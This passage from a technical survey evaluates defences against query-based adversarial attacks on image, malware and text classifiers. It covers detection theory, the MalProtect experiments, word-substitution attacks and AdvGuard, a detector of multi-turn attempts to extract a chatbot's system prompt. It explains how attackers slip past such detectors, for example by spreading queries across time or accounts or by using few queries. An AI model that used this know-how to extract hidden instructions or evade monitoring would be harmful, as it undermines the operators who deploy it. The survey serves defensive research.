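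These attackers could calculate gradients, whereas a query attacker sees only answers. But they did not always need the detector's parameters. On MNIST, the attacker trained a copy of the first detector on separate data, and examples built against the copy succeeded against the original 98% of the time. If a service visibly rejects flagged queries, a label-only attacker can count each rejection as a failure. In HopSkipJumpAttack, this means recording φ = +1 only when the label is wrong and the query is accepted. The search may then take more queries, and each rejection may carry a penalty, so the detector can make an attack harder without preventing it.

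Theory also gives a reason to expect difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general if normal and abnormal data overlap, and gives detectors for cases where a fixed gap separates them. An adversarial image lies within ε of a normal one, so any gap is at most ε wide.

### What a robust detector would imply

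Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compares detection with the better-studied problem of building a classifier that cannot be fooled. The detector in the theorem returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust at distance ε for an original x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. From such a detector Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

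1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of x′.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search in step 2 must find an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x itself, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never returns a wrong label within that distance of x. The classifier's answer is therefore correct.

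Conversely, a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore doubles the distance it can cover, but gains little beyond that.

The constructed classifier is useless in practice because step 2 requires a search that is intractable for a neural network. The theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible, but it is useful for checking published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the results are wrong. This reasoning could fail if unlimited computation at query time makes robust classification easier, but Tramèr cites evidence that the limiting factor is training data, and the construction needs no more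 data than the detector did.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results of 12 implied such a breakthrough. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 20/255. By the theorem, a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 would then exist, when the best known had 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, which explains the high figures. Where robustness was mathematically proven, the results fitted the theorem closely. A detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier had 39% at 4/255.

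The theorem concerns the worst possible alteration, so a detector may still stop a careless attacker or one with few queries. It does not apply to inputs that are far from any normal one, such as an X-ray sent to a traffic-sign classifier, or to stateful defences, whose answer depends on earlier queries as well as on x. For malware, the theorem covers any distance, including the number of changed features, but the proof relies on distance being the same in both directions. It therefore does not carry over directly to an attacker who can add features but not remove them.

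### Honest inputs that look atypical

An OOD detector can also flag inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. This can happen when customers buy new cameras, photograph in winter, or start sending scans, because their inputs drift away from the training data. Researchers use the term covariate shift for a change in appearance that leaves the classes the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for these detectors, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which should still count as normal.

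Many detectors don't treat it that way. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all the detectors it tested react to covariate shift. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods that were nearly perfect on a classic benchmark did much worse once the normal data included shifted images. A score based only on low-level image statistics was also nearly perfect on the classic benchmark, so success there may have had little to do with recognising unfamiliar content.

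Mei and colleagues measured how drift affects a defence. They protected a digit classifier trained on MNIST from an attacker who sent pictures of clothing, and set each detector's threshold so that 95% of honest queries would pass. The honest users sent digits from either MNIST or USPS, a dataset from another source.

| Detector | Attack queries passed, honest users send MNIST | Attack queries passed, honest users send USPS |
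|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.3% | 56.8% |
| Energy | 2.2% | 53.1% |
| PRADA | 95.6% | 100% |
| Mei and colleagues' stream test | 0% | 8.0% |

To keep accepting the drifted digits, the defender has to set the confidence threshold so low that more than half of the clothing pictures also pass. If the defender leaves the threshold unchanged, honest users trigger false alarms. The stream test works much better, though with a window of 16 queries instead of 8.

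A small adversarial perturbation changes an input's appearance but not its true class, so training a detector to ignore blur, noise and new cameras may also make it ignore the attack.

### Hardened detectors under attack

Recent research on "robust" OOD detection mostly aims to build detectors that ignore the perturbation. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe two attacks on a detector's score. One alters a normal input to lower its score and cause a false alarm, and the other alters an abnormal input to raise its score and get it accepted. A detector that resists the first attack still accepts a normal photograph after someone has perturbed it. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, explicitly treat rejecting attacked normal images as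 an error.

A defender against query attacks needs a detector that rejects adversarial queries. A high robustness figure from this literature may mean that the detector would accept an adversarially perturbed image of a dog. The second attack is relevant when the attacker has to submit something truly abnormal.

Even hardened detectors lose much of their accuracy under strong attacks. *RODEO* (2025) treats one CIFAR-10 class at a time as normal and the others as abnormal. Its mean AUROC was 87.4% without an attack and 85.6% under a black-box attack, but 70.2% under a gradient attack of 1,000 steps and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. For the hardest class, AutoAttack reduced AUROC from 74.0% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The small loss under the black-box attack is encouraging for a service that hides its model, though the attack may just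 have been weak.

Li, Chang and Chen raised AUROC by 7.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.18 on CIFAR-100 over the best earlier defence. Those figures are averages over one test without an attack and five with different attacks, so they don't show how well the detector performs against the most damaging attack. Making the classifier robust does not solve the problem. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that training must include attacks on both normal and abnormal data.

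Stoica and colleagues add random noise to several copies of each input, take the median score, and raise it for inputs that already look normal and whose scores vary little across the copies. They report AUROC under attack up to 40 points higher than that of earlier methods. More noise makes the detector more robust but worsens detection when there is no attack. They argue that the median and the spread of the scores resist gradient attacks. However, Carlini and Wagner overcame a randomised detector by averaging over its randomness, and an attacker could try the same here.

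AUROC also overstates the usefulness of a detector that must work at a very low false-positive rate. If normal and abnormal scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 90% catches only about 14% of abnormal inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and one with an AUROC of 98% catches only about half.

Some out-of-distribution scores fail even without an attacker. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector not trained on labelled examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing, and the best averaged 53.1%. Good results on photographs are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other kinds of data.

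A defender can check whether OOD detection applies by setting the threshold on one month of legitimate traffic and measuring false alarms on later months, after drift has had time to appear. The defender should then use that threshold to test the detector separately on the queries an attacker makes while searching and on the finished adversarial examples, because it may catch the first and miss the second. At least one of the attacks tested should count a rejection as a failed query. For small changes to images, the evidence gives little reason to expect a detector to pass this test. Larger changes give the detector more signal, as when an attacker has to add hundreds of features to a program or use rarer words that raise a sentence's perplexity (its unlikelihood under a language model).

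## Judging the detectors on malware

Adding hundreds of features to a program should help an attacker evade similarity detection but may make OOD detection easier. The best evidence on both points comes from Rashid and Such, who compared three earlier detectors with MalProtect, a stateful defence they designed for malware. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

### The experiment

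Rashid and Such used three collections of programs, with equal numbers of benign and malicious ones. DREBIN here means the dataset, not the classifier of the same name that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked.

| Dataset | Platform | Features | Programs per class | Malware samples attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | Android | 10,000 | 15,778 | 234 |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows | 22,761 | 19,696 | 230 |
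| DREBIN | Android | 58,975 | 5,560 | 229 |

The paper tests each detector in front of six classifiers that already had some protection against adversarial examples. One was a neural network hardened by defensive distillation, which smooths the network's outputs, and another had adversarial examples in its training data. Two combined the votes of several models, one by majority and the other by veto, where a single "malware" vote decides the answer. The last two, Morphence and StratDef, are moving-target defences, which vary the model that answers.

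The attackers saw only labels and did not know a detector was present. They added features from benign programs to the malware with each query. The black-box attacker picked these features at random, while the gray-box attacker had the classifier's training data and favoured features common in benign software. An attack succeeded only if a query got past the detector and the classifier then labelled it benign.

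The L0 detector, the simplest of the earlier detectors, flags a query that differs from any stored query in fewer than ten features. PRADA, used here with a threshold δ of 0.9, tests whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector flags a query if the mean distance to its 50 nearest stored queries is too small.

### Evasion and false positives

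Without a stateful defence, the black-box attack evaded the classifiers more than 70% of the time on average, and evaded some of them every time. With the earlier detectors, it still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. Against MalProtect, its success rate peaked at about 18%. MalProtect detected the attacks after about five queries on AndroZoo, seven on SLEIPNIR and two on DREBIN.

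The table gives the success rates of the stronger gray-box attack.

| Dataset | No stateful defence (peak) | L0 detector | PRADA | Chen and colleagues' detector | MalProtect (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the figures for the three earlier detectors are averages over all the classifiers, whereas MalProtect's are its best cases. A fairer figure for MalProtect is the highest success rate the gray-box attack reached against it, about 20%. Eight of the nine averages for the earlier detectors are well above that, and PRADA's 19.3% on SLEIPNIR roughly equals it. Most of these averages are lower than the 60% reported for the weaker black-box attack, possibly because the averages include attacks with very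 small query budgets.

PRADA's result on SLEIPNIR is less impressive given its false positives. A detector that flagged every query would reduce the attack success rate to zero, and PRADA went some way towards flagging every query. To measure false positives, Rashid and Such put each detector in front of the adversarially trained network and sent it a mixture of adversarial examples, ordinary malware and benign programs. PRADA's false-positive rate was very high on nearly all the datasets, and that of Chen and colleagues' detector was high on both Android datasets. The L0 detector and MalProtect wrongly flagged few benign programs, and MalProtect's rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone.

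Accuracy hides this problem. Adversarial examples made up 10% to 90% of the queries, and the rest were half malware and half benign. A system that labels everything malware is 95% accurate when 90% of the queries are adversarial, because only 5% are benign, but it is only 55% accurate when 10% are adversarial. MalProtect's accuracy stayed above 90% over the whole range, which such a system could not achieve.

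However, the test was too small to show whether MalProtect's false-positive rate is low enough for a busy service. Each mixture contained about a thousand queries, of which at most about 450 were benign. Even if a detector flagged none of those, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.67%, or 6,700 false alarms per million benign queries. The benign programs were also distinct samples in random order. A real scanner receives successive versions of the same app, which are the benign queries most likely to resemble each other.

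### Why the earlier detectors failed

Rashid and Such attribute the failure of the earlier detectors to how attackers alter malware. The attacker adds or replaces whole features instead of making small changes to thousands of values, and each feature can affect the verdict considerably. The attack therefore needs fewer queries, usually 100 or fewer in their experiments, and the queries can differ widely from one another. They conclude that a single similarity or OOD test is inadequate for malware.

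Part of the distance between queries comes from changing the published attacks, which add one feature per query, to add several at a time. The L0 detector would have flagged the second query of the original attacks, because it would differ from the first in only one feature. The experiment therefore shows that similarity detection fails against attackers who take large steps. Such attackers are realistic, since adding more benign code is easy, but the result does not mean that all query attacks on malware classifiers produce dissimilar queries.

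The conclusion about OOD detection has weaker support. PRADA was the only OOD detector among the three, and it uses the distances between queries without comparing the queries with the training data. Rashid and Such list, but did not test, two defences that make this comparison. MalProtect also makes it, and its results suggest that the comparison is a large part of why it works.

### How MalProtect combines its indicators

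MalProtect computes six scores for each new query q. It stores recent queries from all users in a shared history Q and also uses statistics from the training data D. In the formulas below, |q| is the number of features present in q, and r(q) is the reconstruction error, which measures how much an autoencoder's output differs from q.

| Indicator | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closeness to the nearest stored query | (mean distance in D − smallest distance from q to Q) / mean distance in D |
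| 2 | Features shared with a stored query | (most features q shares with any query in Q − mean number shared in D) / mean number shared in D |
| 3A | Number of features, against the training data | (\|q\| − mean number in D) / mean number in D |
| 3B | Number of features, against the history | (\|q\| − C) / C |
| 4A | Reconstruction error, against the training data | (r(q) − largest error in D) / largest error in D |
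| 4B | Reconstruction error, against the history | (r(q) − C′) / C′ |

C is the mean number of features among the stored queries plus three standard deviations, and C′ is the mean of their reconstruction errors plus three standard deviations. All distances are L0 distances.

Indicator 2 is specific to malware and detects queries that share unusually many features. Every query keeps the features that the malicious function needs, so this overlap remains even when the queries are far apart. Indicators 3A and 3B instead detect programs with far more features than normal.

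In an invented example, programs in the training data have 80 features on average, and two programs typically share 20 and differ in 120. The limit C is 200 features. The largest reconstruction error in the training data is 0.05, and the limit C′ is 0.044. The history already contains the original version of each program. The table compares a small and a large addition to malware with 60 features, and a harmless update to a benign app with 80 features.

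| Indicator | Malware plus 5 features | Malware plus 400 features | Benign app plus 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | −2.33 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3A | −0.19 | 4.75 | 0.06 |
| 3B | −0.68 | 1.30 | −0.58 |
| 4A | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4B | −0.55 | 0.82 | −0.55 |

The reconstruction errors here are 0.02 for the programs with small additions and 0.08 for the one with the large addition. Indicator 1 detects the small step and misses the large one, while indicators 3A to 4B do the reverse, so the combination covers both kinds of attacker. But the benign update scores almost the same as the small step on every indicator, and is slightly more suspicious on indicators 2 and 3A. No weighting of these six scores could reliably separate an attacker who takes small steps from a developer who scans each new version of an app.

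Rashid and Such say the scores lie between 0 and 1, but the example shows that the formulas can give values outside this range. MalProtect must therefore rescale or cap the scores in another step.

A second model, the decision model, turns the scores into a verdict. Rashid and Such tried a small neural network and a logistic regression, which performed about equally well. The standard form of logistic regression is

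P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢSᵢ)))

where Sᵢ are the scores and the model learns the weights wᵢ and the constant b from examples. Rashid and Such generated just over a thousand examples by sending MalProtect both legitimate queries and attack queries built from the training data. The defender therefore does not have to set a separate threshold for each indicator, but does need examples of attacks, and the weights may not suit an attack unlike them.

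The researchers then measured how strongly each indicator influenced MalProtect's decisions. Indicator 4A, the reconstruction error compared with the training data, had the most influence for both decision models on all three datasets. This error comes from an autoencoder, which is an OOD detector, so OOD detection contributed more than similarity did. Adding hundreds of features to a program changes the reconstruction error far more than a small perturbation to an image does.

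An autoencoder might still not work as well alone, because an indicator's influence on the decision model is little evidence of how well MalProtect would perform without the other indicators. To test that, a defender would have to remove the indicators one at a time and repeat the attacks. The ranking may also depend on the attacks in the training examples. If more of those attacks had added one feature at a time, the model would probably have relied more on indicator 1.

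### The adaptive attack and the limited history

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knows how MalProtect works. This attacker adds fewer features per query and removes some others, which keeps the total number of features closer to normal and leaves fewer features in common between queries. The attacker could send up to 500 queries. They ran the attack only against the adversarially trained network, and only on AndroZoo and DREBIN because their rules for SLEIPNIR do not allow features to be removed.

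The attack did not evade MalProtect much more often than before. In some cases its success rate fell as the attacker removed more features, probably because some of them were benign features that had helped the program pass as benign. The same attack had average success rates of 72.9% against the L0 detector, 61.9% against PRADA and 67.7% against Chen and colleagues' detector, although it was not designed to evade them.

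That is encouraging, but the attack follows a fixed procedure. A fully informed attacker could calculate the indicators' scores and use them to choose its changes, which this attack does not do. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on the randomised image detector also looked weak, and they defeated the detector only after redesigning the attack. One failed adaptive attack on one classifier is therefore limited evidence that MalProtect is robust.

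MalProtect's history holds the latest 10,000 queries. On a service that receives a million queries a day, that covers about 14 minutes, so an attacker who waits longer than that between queries would never have two in the history together. Rashid and Such acknowledge this possibility but consider it less practical, since the attacker would have to know the size of the history, accept the delay and still evade the classifier. Indicators 3A and 4A would still work, because they compare each query with the training data. For the same reason, they can also be applied to a finished adversarial example from a zero-query attack.

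MalProtect's response time grows in proportion to the number of queries it stores. With 10,000 stored queries, it took up to 0.4 seconds to answer on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and up to 0.6 seconds on DREBIN, so a million would take 40 to 60 seconds on the same hardware. A fast graphics processor cut the times for 10,000 queries to between 0.21 and 0.41 seconds.

Storage is less of a problem, although the reported 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries must be too low. That is eight bytes per program, whereas a list of 60 features out of 10,000, stored as feature numbers, takes about 100 bytes. Even at that size, the whole history would take only about a megabyte.

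### Whether the comparison was fair

The earlier detectors might have done better with other settings. Chen and colleagues' detector normally compares encodings from a trained network, but Rashid and Such dropped the encoder because they considered it inapplicable to malware, and compared the feature lists directly. An encoder trained on pairs of programs, one with benign code added, might have learned to ignore such additions. Without an encoder, the detector is vulnerable to the changes that are easiest for malware attackers to make.

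Rashid and Such derived a separate threshold for Chen and colleagues' detector from each training set: 94.6 for AndroZoo, 44.4 for SLEIPNIR and 34.4 for DREBIN. These must be numbers of differing features, since an L2 distance of 94.6 would mean that almost 9,000 of AndroZoo's 10,000 features differed. The L0 detector had a threshold of 10 on all three datasets. The two detectors' thresholds are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues' detector uses the mean distance to 50 neighbours, which is larger than the distance to the nearest one used by the L0 detector. But the differences between the datasets suggest that a single threshold is unlikely to suit all of them.

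Rashid and Such explain that a threshold below 10 could easily miss attacks, but this does not show that 10 is high enough. The L0 detector had few false positives, so there may have been room to raise its threshold. When the response to a flagged query is "malware", a false alarm on real malware does no harm, so only false alarms on benign programs limit how high the threshold can go. A fairer test would raise the threshold until the L0 detector and MalProtect had the same false-positive rate, then compare their evasion rates. A higher threshold would catch moderate steps, though probably not additions of several hundred features.

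The threshold for Chen and colleagues' detector has the opposite problem. If only 0.1% of the training programs fall below it, about one legitimate query in a thousand should trigger an alarm, provided the traffic resembles the training data. The high false-positive rates on the Android datasets don't fit this, and Rashid and Such don't explain them. PRADA's threshold of 0.9 came from work on images, where Juuti and colleagues needed different values for digits and traffic signs. Its false positives on malware may have occurred only because the threshold needed adjusting, or because distances between programs are too far from a normal distribution for PRADA to work at all.

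MalProtect also learned from labelled attacks, while the earlier detectors used fixed rules. If the attacks in its training examples resembled those in the test, its lead is partly due to having seen similar attacks before. Comparing it with an L0 detector or a plain autoencoder whose threshold had been tuned on the same examples would separate this benefit from that of the six indicators.

Finally, the researchers were testing their own defence. They had more reason to refine MalProtect than its competitors, and Rashid had also worked on StratDef, one of the six classifiers. The results may still be right, but the choices above mostly favour MalProtect, and independent researchers would be more likely to question them. Settings alone are unlikely to explain the large gap on DREBIN, where every earlier detector allowed average success rates of at least 62%. They are more likely to explain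 the smaller gap between MalProtect and PRADA on SLEIPNIR.

### Detectors built for malware

*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) presented a stateful defence for malware classifiers in December 2022, before MalProtect, which Rashid and Such describe as the first. The earlier defence, called stateful query analysis, protects classifiers for industrial devices connected to the internet. Esmaeili and colleagues tested it on malware for ARM processors, which are common in such devices. Rashid and Such did not include it in their comparison.

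Esmaeili and colleagues assume that an attack is a sequence of highly similar queries, an assumption that Rashid and Such reject for malware. Esmaeili and colleagues' detector, which Feng and colleagues call IIoT-SDA, encodes a program's bytes as a grid. One convolutional network encodes each query so that the detector can measure similarity, and another acts as a classifier. The encoder's training uses the Mahalanobis distance. The detector keeps a separate history for each account and rejects a query that is too close to its nearest neighbours. Feng and colleagues later tested it against adaptive attackers.

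Esmaeili and colleagues report that the detector caught 93.1% of a wide range of adversarial examples. This does not necessarily contradict MalProtect's results, though it appears to, because the detectors faced different attacks and received different representations of a program. An attack that changes a byte matrix in small steps, as an image attack changes pixels, will produce the similar queries that the detector is designed to catch. The 93.1% also has to be weighed against the false-positive rate on successive versions of legitimate software, because a byte-level encoder may place those versions close together.

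The existence of such an encoder weakens Rashid and Such's reason for leaving out Chen and colleagues' encoder. We don't know whether it would have recognised programs that differ by hundreds of added features.

A detector can also compare whole program files and avoid choosing features at all. One common method treats each file as a set of short byte sequences and measures the overlap between two sets A and B by the Jaccard similarity:

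J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two sets is the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in either. Computing J for every pair of large files is slow, so the detector estimates it with MinHash, which hashes every element of a set with the same function and keeps only the smallest result. Two sets have the same smallest hash with probability J, so the fraction of matches across a few hundred hash functions is a good estimate of J.

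Jaccard similarity ignores features that both programs lack, so it avoids the problem that Blacklight's fingerprints would have with sparse feature lists. But added code still lowers it. In the example above, the malware and its copy with 5 extra features have a similarity of 60/65, or 92%. With 400 extra features, the similarity falls to 60/460, or 13%. Two typical programs that each have 80 features and share 20 have a similarity of 20/140, or 14%, so the attacker's two queries are slightly less alike by this measure than two unrelated programs. MalProtect's indicator 2 does better here because it counts shared features without dividing by the total, and 60 is still well above the usual 20.

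Whole-file similarity also matches members of the same malware family, which often share most of their code, so an analyst who submits a batch of them would look like an attacker. The defender can reduce these false alarms by also requiring the classifier's malware score to fall from one similar query to the next, as it tends to during a successful attack. This works even if the service returns only labels, because the defender still sees the scores. With only two or three similar files, however, the scores will often fall by chance. Three unrelated scores are in decreasing order one time in six, compared with less than 1% of the time for five.

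### Evidence from real programs

Rashid and Such changed only feature lists, so some of the evasions they counted may correspond to broken programs. Researchers still work this way for practical reasons, and *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) argues that it allows more controlled experiments.

Even when an attack produces complete programs, many of them may not work. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked whether altered Android apps behaved like the originals by comparing the calls each made to the operating system while running. Only 28 of 50 apps altered by one 2023 attack did. Adjusting for this lowers the attack's success rate on one classifier from 84% to an estimated 48%. Scano and colleagues also re-ran Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The original software produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts on one classifier,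 and none ran correctly. After repairs, at least 12 of 50 apps still behaved differently from the originals.

If a similar share of Rashid and Such's adversarial examples would not have worked, all their evasion rates are too high. The ranking of the detectors would stay the same if each detector's evasions included the same share of broken programs. But side-effect features could change the ranking, because they would push real queries further apart and add features to each. That would make similarity detection harder and help MalProtect's indicators 3A and 3B.

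Similarity detection can fail even when an attacker changes a program very little. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested it on real Windows programs, with an attack designed to alter them as little as possible. The defences used fuzzy hashes, which give similar codes to files that have long stretches in common, and compared each file with a database of known malware. In the hardest test for the attacker, the database contained the original of every altered program. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, and almost every time at 0.1%. These defences store malware samples and stateful defences store queries, but both must recognise an altered copy of a program they already hold. The result supports Rashid and Such's finding that similarity alone protects malware classifiers poorly, and it does not depend on the attacker taking large steps or on programs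 being represented as feature lists.

Newer attacks also give a stateful defence very few queries to examine. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware classifiers that returned only labels. The attacker first practised on a substitute classifier, and the attack then succeeded on 78.8% of malware samples within 20 queries, using 7.4 on average. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time and needed 3.6 queries on average. Scano and colleagues report average success rates of 96% and 85% on two datasets within ten queries, before adjusting for apps that no longer worked. The research classifiers in both studies had no stateful defence, so it is unknown how many of these attacks one would have stopped.

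A detector that averages the distance to 50 neighbours would have little chance of stopping these attacks. If the nearest ordinary programs lie 120 features away and the threshold is the 94.6 that Rashid and Such calculated for AndroZoo, even attack queries only 5 features apart would not trigger an alarm until 12 of them were in the history. Most of these attacks would be over by then. Averaging over fewer neighbours would help against queries this close together, but not against queries further apart than the threshold.

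MalProtect needed between two and seven queries to detect the attacks in its own tests, so it might stop some of the newer attacks and miss others. Against an attack of three or four queries, the query history contains little evidence, so MalProtect relies mostly on the indicators that can judge a single program. Those indicators compare the program with the training data, which becomes outdated as software changes. McFadden and colleagues found that Android classifiers lost much of their accuracy over three years without retraining. Rashid and Such split their programs into training and test sets at random, so their false-positive rates do not measure how often MalProtect would flag benign apps released a year or two after its autoencoder was trained.

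## Judging the detectors on text

Word-substitution attacks favour similarity detection because replacing one word in a review changes little, so successive queries stay close together. Malware attackers, by contrast, can add hundreds of features at a time. But legitimate customers also send similar texts when they correct a draft and resubmit it, or ask the same question in different words.

### Three measures of similarity

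Jaccard similarity can compare two texts by the words they share. Edit distance is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Embeddings compare meaning instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, after training that places texts with similar meanings close together. Detectors usually compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

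sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose the store already holds the review "The plot was dull and the acting was poor". The table compares it with another customer's review and with an attacker's next query. The embedding scores are assumed, and the other scores are exact.

| New query | Shared words | Edit similarity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: "Poor acting and a dull plot" | 5/8 = 0.63 | 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 | 0.90 |
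| Attacker: "The plot was dull and the acting was weak" | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 | 0.95 |

The measures give very different scores to the customer's review. It shares most of its words with the stored review and means the same, but the order is so different that almost every word needs an edit. With a threshold of 0.8, edit similarity would flag only the attacker, while embedding similarity would flag both the attacker and the customer. Embedding similarity would have the advantage if an attacker paraphrased whole sentences, because it would still match queries that edit similarity would miss.

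### Detecting a sequence of queries

Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) presented a stateful defence for language classifiers in *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems*. They call it stateful query analysis, the same name as the malware detector of Esmaeili and colleagues, and the two papers share three authors. Both detectors assume that an attacker has to send many highly similar queries. The text version keeps a history of queries and looks for suspiciously similar sequences, to detect an attack before the attacker has a finished adversarial example. A University of Guelph notice of Maghsoudimehrabani's doctoral work describes the text version as a standalone filter that works alongside an existing language model.

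The reported detection rate is over 99.9% against several black-box attacks. This rate is plausible for attacks that change one word at a time, but it is of little use without the false-positive rate on customers who rewrite their texts.

Newer attacks also send fewer queries. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) compared attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews. TextFooler needed 107 queries on average, PWWS needed 1,439, and an attack that learns in advance which words matter needed 39. Jin and colleagues' own count for TextFooler on long reviews was about ten times higher, so these counts probably depend heavily on the implementation. Enhos and colleagues' attack tries substitutions that have worked on other reviews. When they collected the substitutions from a similar model instead of the target, the attack needed about 30 queries and succeeded 99.3%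 of the time.

They present the low query count as a way to avoid detectors such as stateful query analysis, but did not test the attack against one. Thirty queries would be too few to trigger a rule that requires 50 similar neighbours. A rule that flags the second near-copy could still catch the attack at many points, because the attack changes only about 5% of the words in a review.

A more recent detector protects chatbots. Its target is an attacker who tries, often over several questions, to make a large language model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer has written. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, call the detector AdvGuard. It works in three stages:

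1. A classifier examines each prompt alone and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard computes the embedding of any prompt that passes and links it to the most similar earlier prompt in the session, provided their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. If a group of linked prompts has an unusually high total similarity, a neural network examines the pattern and strength of the links and decides whether they look like an attack.

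Nayan and colleagues explain that the last stage is there because adding up similarities alone can flag customers who ask for clarification, request a rewrite or follow up on a topic. In tests that mixed attacks with several kinds of legitimate traffic, AdvGuard detected 91.1% to 100% of the malicious queries, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. When the legitimate traffic was multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack, with false-positive rates of 1.3% to 3.4%.

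If those rates apply to single prompts, a million legitimate prompts would produce 13,000 to 34,000 false alarms, even with a final stage meant to prevent them. The tolerable rates calculated earlier for a busy service were 0.2% or lower. AdvGuard also judges each session separately, and its threat model excludes attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

### Customers who rephrase and resend

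Research on semantic caches shows how often legitimate queries match each other. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when the embedding of a new query is close enough to that of an old one. A stateful defence does the same calculation, but the designers of a cache want matches, because a match means the model doesn't have to run.

A cache that requires identical wording has few hits because differently worded questions can have very similar meanings, as *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) instead accepts any query whose similarity to a cached one is at least 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so they match.

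Attackers' texts get similar scores. In Enhos and colleagues' comparison, the average similarity between finished adversarial reviews and their originals ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. The figures are only loosely comparable because the encoders differ, but a threshold low enough to match all the attackers' texts would probably also match the two weather queries.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the underlying limit for caches, and it carries over directly to detectors. Let s_attack be the similarity of two attack queries and s_benign that of two legitimate ones. If

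s_benign ≥ s_attack

then every threshold that flags the attack pair also flags the legitimate pair. A better threshold cannot help, and the defender needs a different measure or additional evidence.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms only gradually. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing cache on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. Even at a threshold of 0.97, the cache matched about 20% of the duplicates. For a detector with a store shared by all users, each of those matches would be a false alarm. If 5% of a service's queries rephrased an earlier one and 20% of those matched, 1% of all queries would cause false alarms. Quora pairs are unusually similar, however, so a defender should measure both the share of rephrased queries and their match rate on real traffic.

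*LaCache* (2026) sets its threshold using 500 pairs of harmless paraphrases. The threshold is the similarity that 95% of the pairs exceeded, or 0.80, whichever is lower. A detector with the same threshold would flag at least 95% of such paraphrases. To flag only 0.2%, it would need a threshold that only one of the 500 pairs exceeded, and one pair is too little evidence for setting a threshold.

All three measures give exact duplicates a similarity of 1, so any threshold will flag them, but the service can return its earlier answer.

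Similarity detection is most likely to work where customers submit long texts they wrote independently. Changing one word in a 161-word review gives an edit similarity of 160/161, or 99.4%. Enhos and colleagues found that TextFooler's finished reviews had 14% of their words changed, so even these would score about 86%. Two people who review the same film are very unlikely to write texts that similar. Form letters, quoted articles and corrected drafts would still closely match other submissions, but a defender can measure how common they are. With short chatbot questions, an attacker's variants are much harder to distinguish from ordinary rephrasing.

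### Rare words and unusual features

Word substitutions often introduce rare words, and some OOD detectors for text check for them. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), which Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. If the classifier's confidence in its original answer then falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text. It would flag a review classified as "positive" only because it contains "needy" instead of "poor", but not a review whose rare words have little effect on the classifier's confidence.

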